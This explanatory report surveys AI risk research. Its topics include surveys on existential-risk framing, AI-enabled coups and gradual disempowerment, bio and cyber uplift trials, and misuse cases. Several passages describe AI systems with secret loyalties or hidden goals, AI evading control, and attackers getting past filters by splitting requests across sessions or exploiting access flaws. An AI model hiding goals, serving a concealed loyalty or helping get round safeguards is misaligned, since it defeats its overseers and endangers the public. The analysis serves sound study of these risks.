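The most direct test of distraction is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), by two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total and assigned each person to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the fourth read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines like New York Times headlines so that they all had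 the same style.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. If extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should rate these harms lower than people who read nothing. The table gives the average differences between the two groups.

| Study | Participants | AI's capability to cause existential harm | Immediate harms |
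|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | 0.28 higher (5-point scale) | Capability 0.18 higher (5-point scale) |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US and 1,500 in the UK | Not measured in this form | Impact 0.42 lower, likelihood 0.36 higher (10-point scale) |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | 0.25 higher (5-point scale) | Capability 0.12 higher (5-point scale); impact 0.11 higher, likelihood 0.07 higher (10-point scale) |

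The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. Across the groups in the June study, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally.

Only the lower impact rating in May favours the distraction argument. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests some differences will look striking by chance. After they corrected for this, the May result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and none of the June differences for immediate harms met it.

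A rough calculation from the June study's published figures also gives a plausible range for the change in impact, from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The study could therefore have missed a slight distraction effect, but a fall of 0.42 is outside the range. However, the June participants were all American and half of those in May were British, so the experiments do not rule out a larger effect in Britain.

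The researchers do not seem to have been hoping for this result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that any bias ran against it, quoting Hoes's announcement of the paper, in which she called the extinction scenarios "sci-fi doom". In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

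Reading five headlines once is much less exposure than weeks of news coverage. A Blue Rose Research poll dated the day after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 offers a rough check on opinion after heavier exposure. Franzen reports that of about 2,300 respondents, 64 percent thought advanced AI would likely threaten humanity's survival eventually, and 80 percent expected extensive job losses within five to ten years. Concern about jobs was evidently still widespread, but the poll cannot show how people would have answered without the warnings. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, has also criticised the firm's AI polling for leading questions.

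### From public worry to budgets and laws

People can worry about extinction without worrying less about fraud, but officials have limited time to divide between the two. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws this distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence that concern about extinction does not distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. An agenda could do this by determining which experts a ministry invites, without changing any voter's mind.

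Even with complete records, people could disagree about what counts as distraction. Suppose a ministry has ten officials working on AI, all on present abuses. After a wave of warnings, it hires twenty more and assigns eighteen of them to catastrophic risks. The share working on present abuses falls from 100 to 40 percent, while their number rises from ten to twelve. A critic could call this distraction because the share fell, and a defender could cite the increase in number. Settling the disagreement would require knowing whether the ministry would have hired anyone without the warnings.

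The available examples are mixed on whether warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms. OpenAI built its framework around catastrophe and dropped persuasion from pre-release testing because it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. But Etzioni's suspicion about revenue would explain the same decision without any role for fear of extinction. The Contrarian considers the doom talk convenient for the industry but is glad that more lawmakers now discuss regulation seriously. A bipartisan AI safety bill has stalled in Washington, but states and cities have taken a flurry of new action. The warnings will have helped the people Whittaker and Gebru want to protect if those measures also cover fraud and surveillance. Measures limited to catastrophic risk would give the critics better evidence of distraction than any survey of individuals could.

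## The case that concentrated human power is itself a catastrophic risk

OpenAI's framework puts less weight on slow harms that a later government or court could undo, but people who worry about concentrated power think AI could leave governments and courts unable to do so. If they are right, harmful human use can itself end in a permanent catastrophe, so concerns about misuse and worst-case outcomes overlap.

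Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, groups the ways AI could go very badly into five overlapping families in a July 2026 essay, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* They are people using AI for catastrophic cyberattacks or weapons, AI systems escaping human control, a few people taking over the United States or another democracy, authoritarian countries gaining power over democratic ones, and a "hot mess" of lesser troubles with no single cause. Barak expects AI to go well, but guesses that a bad outcome would most likely be a hot mess. Even so, Barak is particularly worried about concentrated power, and would consider a future under a small unelected group a bad one even if everybody were well off.

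### Why rulers have needed other people

Every ruler so far has needed many people to cooperate. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this need protects citizens even where they have no real vote. A state needs workers who pay taxes, officials who apply its laws and soldiers who fight for it. A government can't treat the groups that supply its soldiers and police too badly, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Individual soldiers can also refuse orders. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them.

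Suppose, for illustration, that a president's illegal plan needs 100 people, each with a 2 percent chance of refusing or telling a journalist. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 go along is about 13 percent. If AI systems do most of the work and the plan needs only ten people, the chance rises to about 82 percent. Adding more AI systems would bring little protection against such a plan, because if one copy of a model obeys, the others probably will too. Barak describes this danger as a "country of IRS agents in a datacenter", tax officials who would never leak, blow the whistle or resign if a government sent them after its opponents.

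AI could weaken resistance from outside the government too. Strikes work because somebody needs the workers, and crowds can threaten a government because it doesn't know in advance where they will gather. Kulveit and colleagues think a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it put any pressure on the government. *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours guide for people choosing a career, adds that such a regime could outlast its founder, since AI systems might keep pursuing a dictator's aims after the dictator's death.

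Governments already use AI to watch people, and the less extreme forms of this danger do not require major advances in AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems that enable authoritarian practices under different kinds of government. Features such as mass data pooling and gaps in oversight appeared regardless of the political system and did not depend on very accurate or advanced AI.

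Lasting rule by a few people would require much more, because AI would have to replace most soldiers, officials and workers. In a survey that 80,000 Hours cites, leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but a 50% chance that it would automate all human occupations by 2116. The two questions are so similar that the gap of almost 70 years suggests nobody has a firm estimate. The AI Futures Project forecasts much earlier dates, but its estimate of when AI will beat top experts isn't an estimate of when robots could police a city.

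### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how someone might take over even an established democracy. The report assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and identifies three conditions that would make a coup easier.

AI systems might openly obey a single leader. For example, a president could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow presidential orders. Designers rushed by a threat of war might not settle what the robots should do if an order was illegal.

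Another condition is that AI systems might have a secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could replace most of its researchers with obedient AI systems, then order them to build successors that were secretly loyal to him or her. Each generation would build the same loyalty into the next, perhaps until AI systems with that loyalty controlled military equipment. The last condition is that a few people have exclusive access to AI far more capable than anyone else's and use it to plan, persuade or hack.

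Someone plotting a coup might order military robots to carry it out, hack them, or secretly build a private force in automated factories. They might not need to control the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they kept other forces from intervening. An elected leader could instead use AI within the political system, for example to find legal loopholes and prosecute opponents selectively.

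More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies have hardly ever had one. Forethought attributes this to soldiers who stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same. Robots that replaced those soldiers would have that loyalty only if someone built it in.

The evidence that these conditions will arise is thin. Researchers have trained AI systems to hide their goals, but in 2025 Forethought described such deception as basic and easy to discover. It also said it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent system without others noticing. It expects this to become easier if AI takes over AI research and fewer people see how companies build each model. So the coup scenario partly depends on the same acceleration that worries Paul Christiano.

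The risk of an AI-enabled coup doesn't depend on misalignment, since AI that did exactly what its operators wanted would be a more dependable tool for seizing power than misaligned AI. In a post announcing the report *AI-enabled coups*, one of the researchers called the risk "comparable in importance to AI takeover" and much more neglected.

### How people could lose power gradually

A catastrophe can build up gradually, without starting from a seizure of power. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from an accumulative one. In the accumulative kind, smaller harms weaken society over time until another shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission matters little but the total may do irreversible damage.

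Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with an imagined 2040 in which manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, unemployment and lost rights make one another worse. When a government watches people more closely, they may also resist, and the government may respond with still more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. On this account, the fraud and surveillance that Meredith Whittaker and Timnit Gebru want governments to address are also early stages of a possible catastrophe.

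In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) explains how such harms might combine. Suppose disinformation and cyberattacks would each do 10 units of harm alone. If disinformation kept a parliament from agreeing on how to stop the cyberattacks, the two together might do 50 units instead of 20. Repeated attacks could exhaust a government, much as COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people might have little reason to act, because they could buy protection from much of the damage.

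Bales suggests that these interacting harms could lead to extreme concentration of power, to people gradually handing most decisions to AI systems, or to a society too weak to resist an AI takeover. Bales argues only that this is plausible enough to deserve study. The paper deliberately leaves out most of the ways AI might help, such as strengthening cyber defences, so it can't be used to estimate how likely the catastrophe is.

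Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if nobody plotted against them. Companies would replace workers with AI because their competitors did, and governments would replace officials too. About 60 percent of American national income now goes to workers. If most of it went to the owners of AI instead, governments would depend on taxing AI profits and have less reason to look after their citizens. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI systems for advice and for writing the laws.

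Kulveit and colleagues warn that people could hand over much of their power to AI systems that act too quickly, and on too large a scale, for anyone to oversee. Unlike when power is concentrated in a few people, the rich and politicians might lose control too, and a rule against coups would not prevent that.

### Whether people would stop it

People usually fight back when they lose power. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for mostly leaving this resistance out of their scenarios, in which one harm feeds another, few forces counteract the harms, and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička finds that implausible because people interpret what is happening to them and organise. Their opposition could slow the use of AI or change its direction, but it might also bring serious conflict. The criticism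 is therefore a reason to think a smooth slide into disaster is less likely, but it doesn't show that the future is safe.

Kulveit and colleagues consider whether the economy, culture and government would keep one another in check. They argue that power in one can also distort the others, as when tobacco companies used their wealth to shape laws and public attitudes. A remedy in one area may also create a weakness in another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, the payments would relieve poverty but leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed their taxes.

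Barak has more confidence in voters, as long as they keep a democratic system. Dislike of AI crosses party lines in the United States, and a government would have to respond if AI caused most voters economic pain. Barak worries more about whether the democratic system will last, because legislatures and courts have adopted AI much more slowly than the executive branch. Laws that limit government also don't anticipate AI's abilities, such as identifying people from supposedly anonymous data.

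The risk depends heavily on how quickly AI advances and spreads. Workers, soldiers and taxpayers have the most influence while a government still needs them. If AI takes decades to spread, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect, people could use that influence to demand new protections. They would have far less time if AI research sped up sharply. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that a state could then turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, but adds that the spread of AI to others could help preserve checks on power.

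The scenario also requires many steps. AI has to become capable enough, institutions have to adopt it, someone has to want power and gain control of the systems, and everyone else has to fail to stop them. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin gives a permanent worldwide totalitarian state a low plausibility rating, partly because totalitarian states are rare. Martin thinks somewhat more authoritarian government is likelier, but this would fall short of an existential catastrophe. Martin describes the scores behind the ratings as initial intuitions that lack rigorous evidence.

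However, these steps are not independent. A leader with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to get loyal systems into the army and hide them from auditors. Totalitarian states have been rare partly because rulers needed willing helpers, so their rarity is weaker evidence against the risk if AI removes that need. As with AI-assisted biological attacks, the argument needs evidence that AI is actually removing the obstacle.

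### When politics becomes a catastrophe

The term "concentration of power" can also be applied too loosely, to almost any politics that someone dislikes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, groups the concentration of power with the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. An expert could rate that category as severe because of growing inequality, without expecting anyone to take permanent control.

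Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, set a narrower test with three conditions: AI must enable one actor or a small group to gain power, they must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must be so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. NVIDIA's share of the AI chip market, which they put at 83 percent by value in early 2026, isn't enough on its own. A government that uses AI to harass its critics but can still lose an election also fails. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly require an explanation of how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail.

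The entrenchment condition excludes ordinary politics, but it is hard to apply in time. Nobody can be sure that an election will fail to remove a government until people have tried to vote it out. Waiting for proof would mean acting too late, but a government that acted on suspicion could use warnings of entrenchment against its rivals.

### When the remedies conflict

Barak sees a conflict between restricting access to AI and spreading it. To keep weapons from terrorists, a government might allow only approved people to use the strongest models. That would reduce the number of possible attackers but give a few officials and executives an advantage over everyone else. Wide access limits that advantage but gives the same abilities to more potential attackers. Restricting access had a similar drawback when Anthropic paused releases of new advanced models in November, since the public had to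 wait for models that already existed inside the company.

Forethought recommends different rules for different abilities:

| What the AI can do | Who should have access | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Design weapons | Few people, under several government bodies | Neither terrorists nor one official should control it |
| Hack computer systems | First the people who protect critical systems, then others | Defenders can fix weaknesses before attackers find them |
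| Carry out AI research | Employees and outside auditors | More people can look for secret loyalties |
| Plan strategy | The public, in most cases | Nobody gains an overwhelming advantage |

Whether to combine AI companies into one government project is a similar choice. A single project could better protect its models from theft and would have no rival to race against. But it would leave the army dependent on one supplier, and no equally capable outsider could check that supplier's systems. Forethought therefore advises against a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

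Monitoring raises the same problem. Barak thinks fear of detection is more likely to make a foreign agent give up than the expectation that a model will refuse, but detection requires a company to keep and examine records of what people type. Martin warns that even surveillance that is necessary against dangerous individuals could expand and become permanent. Barak suggests letting AI systems read the records under strict rules about what they may report, with no human access. That would keep curious employees out, but whoever wrote the rules could still decide whom the systems reported.

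Forethought and Barak also disagree about what an AI system should do if asked to help with a coup. Forethought wants it to refuse and alert independent people. Barak supports training AI to have good character, but doesn't want an "AI Snowden" that leaks secrets. Barak argues that a model working on classified material would know too little about the outside world to recognise an illegitimate order, and would instead give legislatures, courts, journalists and the public strong AI to scrutinise the government. Hadshar told the interviewer Qureshi that she also favours giving several branches of government the best AI.

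Some measures help against several dangers. Checking models for hidden goals could expose both secret loyalties and an AI system's own misaligned aims. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes biological weapons harder to build, and it doesn't restrict anyone's use of AI. Other measures only shift the risk. 80,000 Hours warns that stricter government oversight of AI companies might stop an executive from seizing power but make it easier for an official to do so.

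## How likely are AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks?

No attacker is publicly known to have used AI to make a biological weapon, so the evidence on that scenario comes from trials and forecasts. There is more direct evidence on cyberattacks, because criminals and spies already use AI to break into computer systems, and investigators can often say what they stole or shut down. In both fields, AI developers' frameworks are based on uplift, meaning how much AI helps an attacker, and on the assumption that enough of it could lead to disaster. The evidence on uplift is now fairly good, but there is much less on how often it would lead to disaster.

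### What novices can do with AI in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model how someone makes a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus that medical researchers use to carry genes. They gave 77 randomly chosen participants access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

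Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three of the tasks at the core of the process, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 percent). AI therefore gave no measurable advantage on the result that the researchers had chosen in advance as the most important. It did help with parts of the work. In growing cells, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group than in the internet group reached the stage.

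The models often gave wrong answers when a task depended on exact DNA sequences, and a beginner was unlikely to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how a skilled person does the work. People who used AI more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

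This is good evidence against a very large uplift from the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't rule out a substantial one. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Within its margin of error, the AI group's true success rate could be as high as 2.6 times the internet group's, or about 17 percent. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

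The participants had an advantage over an attacker, since they received a working laboratory and a stocked inventory. Their disadvantages were that they could not study outside the sessions, had only four hours of training in using AI, and worked with models that are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do.

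In December 2025 the British government described a larger effect. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the most advanced systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them. The department did not quantify this help, so it could be anything from the modest gains in Cambridge to something more serious.

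Much of the remaining evidence comes from computer-based studies. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers 57 biology novices and eight sets of written questions and computer tasks, none of which involved laboratory work. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts that laboratory trials would be the strongest evidence, but argues that written tests are still important. They are quick to run on every new model, whereas the Cambridge results appeared six months after the last session, by which time developers had released better models.

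### What AI adds for trained biologists

Anthropic's 2026 trials tested a different group, people with a doctorate in biology but no background in weapons. In one trial, described in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, they had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for making a known virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

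Twelve people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for ten people who used the older Claude Opus 4.6. Six people with only the internet did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 would be notable. Nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical errors. Even someone with a perfect protocol would still have faced difficult laboratory work.

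Five runs with the model working alone averaged 4.0 errors, so the biologists' training added little to what the model could do by itself. However, the groups were small. An earlier group that used Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than the group that used its successor. The earlier group had an extra day to fit in its 16 hours, but this result still suggests that differences of about one error may mean little.

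In a second trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe in detail. Outside experts found that no plan was both likely to succeed and greatly improved by the model. Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists to probe the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and nobody gave it a 4. The specialists complained that it suggested complicated methods over simple ones, presented guesses as confidently as established facts, and built on a user's bad ideas without challenging them.

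The same model scored 57 percent on a test of practical virology questions, where experts averaged 22 percent. The trials suggest that AI helps most with reading and planning, but attackers face other obstacles too, so a developer that looked only at the test score would wrongly conclude that AI had already overtaken the experts. Saving time still helps people who already have the skills and intend to use them, and trials with beginners do not measure that benefit.

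### Turning ability into a probability

A developer may know how much AI helps attackers without knowing how many attacks to expect. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for GovAI, Righetti (2025) tries to work out that number for one scenario, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus that causes an epidemic. Righetti estimates how many people have various levels of training, how many of them could make such a virus, and how many would try.

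| Group | People | Could make the virus now | Could make it with AI coaching | Would try in a year, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with a doctorate and laboratory experience | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 0.3, with or without AI |
| Graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 0.03, rising to 0.06 with AI |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01, rising to 0.02 with AI |

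The model then excludes people the authorities would stop. It assumes that about one in five of the remaining attacks would grow into an epidemic, which would kill around 2.5 million people, with a plausible range of 100,000 to 10 million. The results come from simulations that sample from the range of each input, so multiplying the middle values does not reproduce them exactly.

| Result | Without AI coaching | With AI coaching |
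|---|---|---|
| People who could carry out such an attack | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic each year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths each year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (about 1,200 to 305,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable are much less inclined to attack than the few who already could. A 1 percent yearly chance amounts to one epidemic a century, or roughly a 10 percent chance in any decade. Righetti values the 12,000 additional expected deaths at about $100 billion a year and considers this severe enough to count under OpenAI's framework. Righetti's estimate would rise to 50,000 expected deaths a year if AI also helped attackers discover new dangerous viruses, though safeguards would lower all the figures.

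Six subject experts and five superforecasters, who have excellent records on ordinary forecasting questions, reviewed the model. Their middle estimates were somewhat lower than Righetti's, with the yearly chance of an epidemic rising from 0.1 to 0.6 percent and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. The agreement is reassuring about Righetti's judgement, but the reviewers were responding to a model they had not built.

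The most uncertain input is how many people would try. Terrorists have attempted such attacks too rarely for anyone to estimate this by counting past cases. Because the model multiplies its inputs, an error in this one changes the result by about the same proportion. If people were a tenth as likely to try as Righetti assumes, the 1 percent chance would fall to 0.1 percent. If AI made attacks seem so much easier that ten times as many people tried, the chance would be close to 10 percent.

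The higher figure also applies only if a trial finds that AI enables another 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and experts judge the attack plans AI helped write to be satisfactory. Nobody has shown that AI meets this condition. The Cambridge trial found no such increase, but its margin of error extends to about ten percentage points, so it narrowly fails to rule one out. However, its participants were mostly undergraduates and its tasks were simpler. Righetti was a senior author of that trial, so the two pieces of work share some assumptions about what a laboratory trial can reveal.

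*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Forecasting Research Institute, used forecasting to estimate the wider biological risk from language models and how well safeguards would reduce it. Righetti also worked on the GovAI model, so the study is not a fully independent check on it.

### Who has tried

Developers can see some attempts at misuse, but only on their own systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including biological misuse, cyberattacks and conventional weapons. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical, so readers cannot use them to estimate how many users have dangerous aims.

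In one case, the users' motive was close to the one the biological scenario requires. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance code for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's filters blocked many of the requests but missed others, because the group hid its purpose and split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed it. The group test-fired a guided rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours asked Claude why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built a simulation toolkit that did not need Claude. Its members had hardware, expertise and violent intentions, and AI sped up their work but, as far as Anthropic knows, did not give them a working weapon.

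Anthropic's biological filters were off for contractors for eleven months, and its review of that period found no clearly concerning misuse. The Next Web reports that many of those contractors had passed only outside vendors' checks, and that in many cases these checks could not have stopped even a novice attacker. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. On the same platforms, a few contractors later exploited a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview without its blocking biological filters. Anthropic closed the route the day it learned of it from an outside tip.

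The review might have missed someone as careful as the Yemeni group, because a person who spread a project over many innocent-looking questions might never have written anything it would flag. Still, most people with bad intentions are not that careful, and the result fits Righetti's assumption that very few people want to make such a weapon. Outsiders know about the gap only because Anthropic disclosed it. thezvi, initially sceptical of these reports, gave the company credit for the disclosure because it could have withheld much of what it revealed.

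### What AI can do to a computer network

AI models' cyber abilities have advanced faster than their testers expected. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures these abilities on "ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break into on its own. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an older 32-step range, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

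AISI's Zero Energy range imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI did not build in a route for an attacker. It told the models to gain administrator control of the research part of the network, but not how to do it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took about 15 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do any of this on its earlier ranges.

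Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the conditions of the test, which matter as much as the score.

| Condition in the test | Bearing on a real attack |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's safeguards were off | An ordinary customer would meet refusals and monitoring |
| Automated protection ran, but no person or AI responded to alarms | A good security team might notice and expel the intruder |
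| A setup error let the models reach internal services from the start | The models skipped part of the work of getting in, though they had no passwords |
| One Windows protection was off, and the latest security updates were missing | Some real networks would be harder to enter |
| The network was small, with no cloud services or real users | Most organisations look different, and some are messier and easier to attack |
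| No person helped, and the budget was limited | A skilled attacker working with the model might do better |

Most of these conditions made the task easier than an attack on a well-run organisation, but the last made it harder, and AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it measured. Two models found their own way through a carefully defended network when nobody was responding to the attack. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, called the result a significant step up but cautioned that it does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

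According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach the Critical level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help, or by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a single high-level instruction. AISI's Zero Energy test closely resembles the latter. An outside test gives a more limited picture of the ability to exploit unknown flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but had no success against fully hardened targets.

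The safeguards that AISI switched off limit ordinary customers' access to this ability. In OpenAI's own tests of ways to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would get past Astra at least once about 59 percent of the time, and past GPT-5.6 Sol almost every time. In practice, OpenAI also watches for suspicious accounts and may cut one off before the tenth attempt, and one answer is far short of a completed attack. Even so, a safeguard that stops about nine attempts in ten deters casual attackers more than persistent ones.

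### What attackers have actually done

Anthropic's misuse cases contain the most detailed public account of criminals and spies at work with AI.

| Attacker, as Anthropic describes it | Use of AI | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | Sending deceptive emails, and rebuilding malicious software whenever security products detected it | Email records from at least eight organisations, and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority |
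| Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Finding leaked passwords and keys, and extracting data | More than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searching continuously for unknown flaws in security products | About fifty organisations targeted, and student data and citizens' addresses taken |
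| One French-speaking activist | Writing an attack on websites and directing other AI agents | About 140,000 records, including people's political opinions |

These harms are serious for the people whose records were stolen. Anthropic argues that AI has closed much of the gap between state agencies and individuals, and that investigators can no longer tell who is behind an attack from its sophistication. The cases of the activist and the undergraduates support that claim. Even so, the operations ended in theft, spying and extortion. The closest any came to physical harm was the extortion group's claim that it could control the current of electric car chargers in customers' homes, and Anthropic does not report that it did so.

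Evidence of AI-assisted attacks also comes from outside the AI industry. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI tools appeared to have enabled a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people. The attack, which the department detected on November 26, kept several online services offline for days. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) reports that payments continued as normal and that the department had no evidence that the attackers had obtained personal details. The government has not named the AI tools, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* notes that the government's assessment is not a completed forensic finding.

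According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 2026 and judged 80 of them nationally significant. Those figures include attacks without AI, so they don't show how much AI contributed. Since September, the agency has seen a marked rise in attacks that use AI agents to probe many systems at once. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the agency found these tools mostly exploit basic security failures, such as default passwords and badly configured services. The tools let attackers work quickly, persistently and at low cost, but they do little that a competent criminal could not already do by hand.

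That is far from what the strongest models did on Zero Energy. The NCSC expects the gap to narrow. It thinks it highly likely that by 2028 criminals will use AI-powered malicious software in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure, locking up the victim's systems and demanding payment. Such an attack on a hospital system or a water company could plausibly cause deaths, but would probably still fall short of OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

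### Why the abilities have come without a catastrophe

OpenAI first defined its Critical level in 2023, before any model came near it. Within three years a model reached that level for cybersecurity, and no catastrophe has followed. The evidence for the biological scenario is weaker. Since May 2025 Anthropic has protected its models as though they could help a novice make a biological weapon, starting with Claude Opus 4, which came close to Anthropic's limit in a planning trial. Laboratory studies have not yet shown that novices can make one with AI help.

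Safeguards explain some of this. Anthropic found only one case of malicious use of its strongest model families, Fable and Mythos, in which somebody copied a model's abilities by training another on its answers. Good safeguards could explain that, but attackers may also have found the older models sufficient or escaped notice. Attackers using the older models got past the safeguards and stole data before Anthropic banned them. AISI's testers have got around the safeguards of every system they have tried, although the time they needed to find a general method rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models.

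The lack of biological attacks is better explained by how few people want to carry one out. Righetti estimates that about 89,000 people could already do so without AI, yet in the model they cause an epidemic only about once every 670 years. Even if AI has raised the yearly chance to 1 percent, a few years without an epidemic would still be likely, so they are weak evidence for either side.

Many people want to attack computers, but few want to cause a catastrophe. Extortionists need victims who can pay, and spies try to go unnoticed. The Russian-speaking group in Anthropic's account tried to hide from its victims that it was reading their messages. Governments could gain from crippling an enemy's power grid or hospitals, but mostly in a war, and they would face retaliation. This restraint comes from the attackers' aims, not from limits on what AI can do, so it would offer little protection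 if those aims changed.

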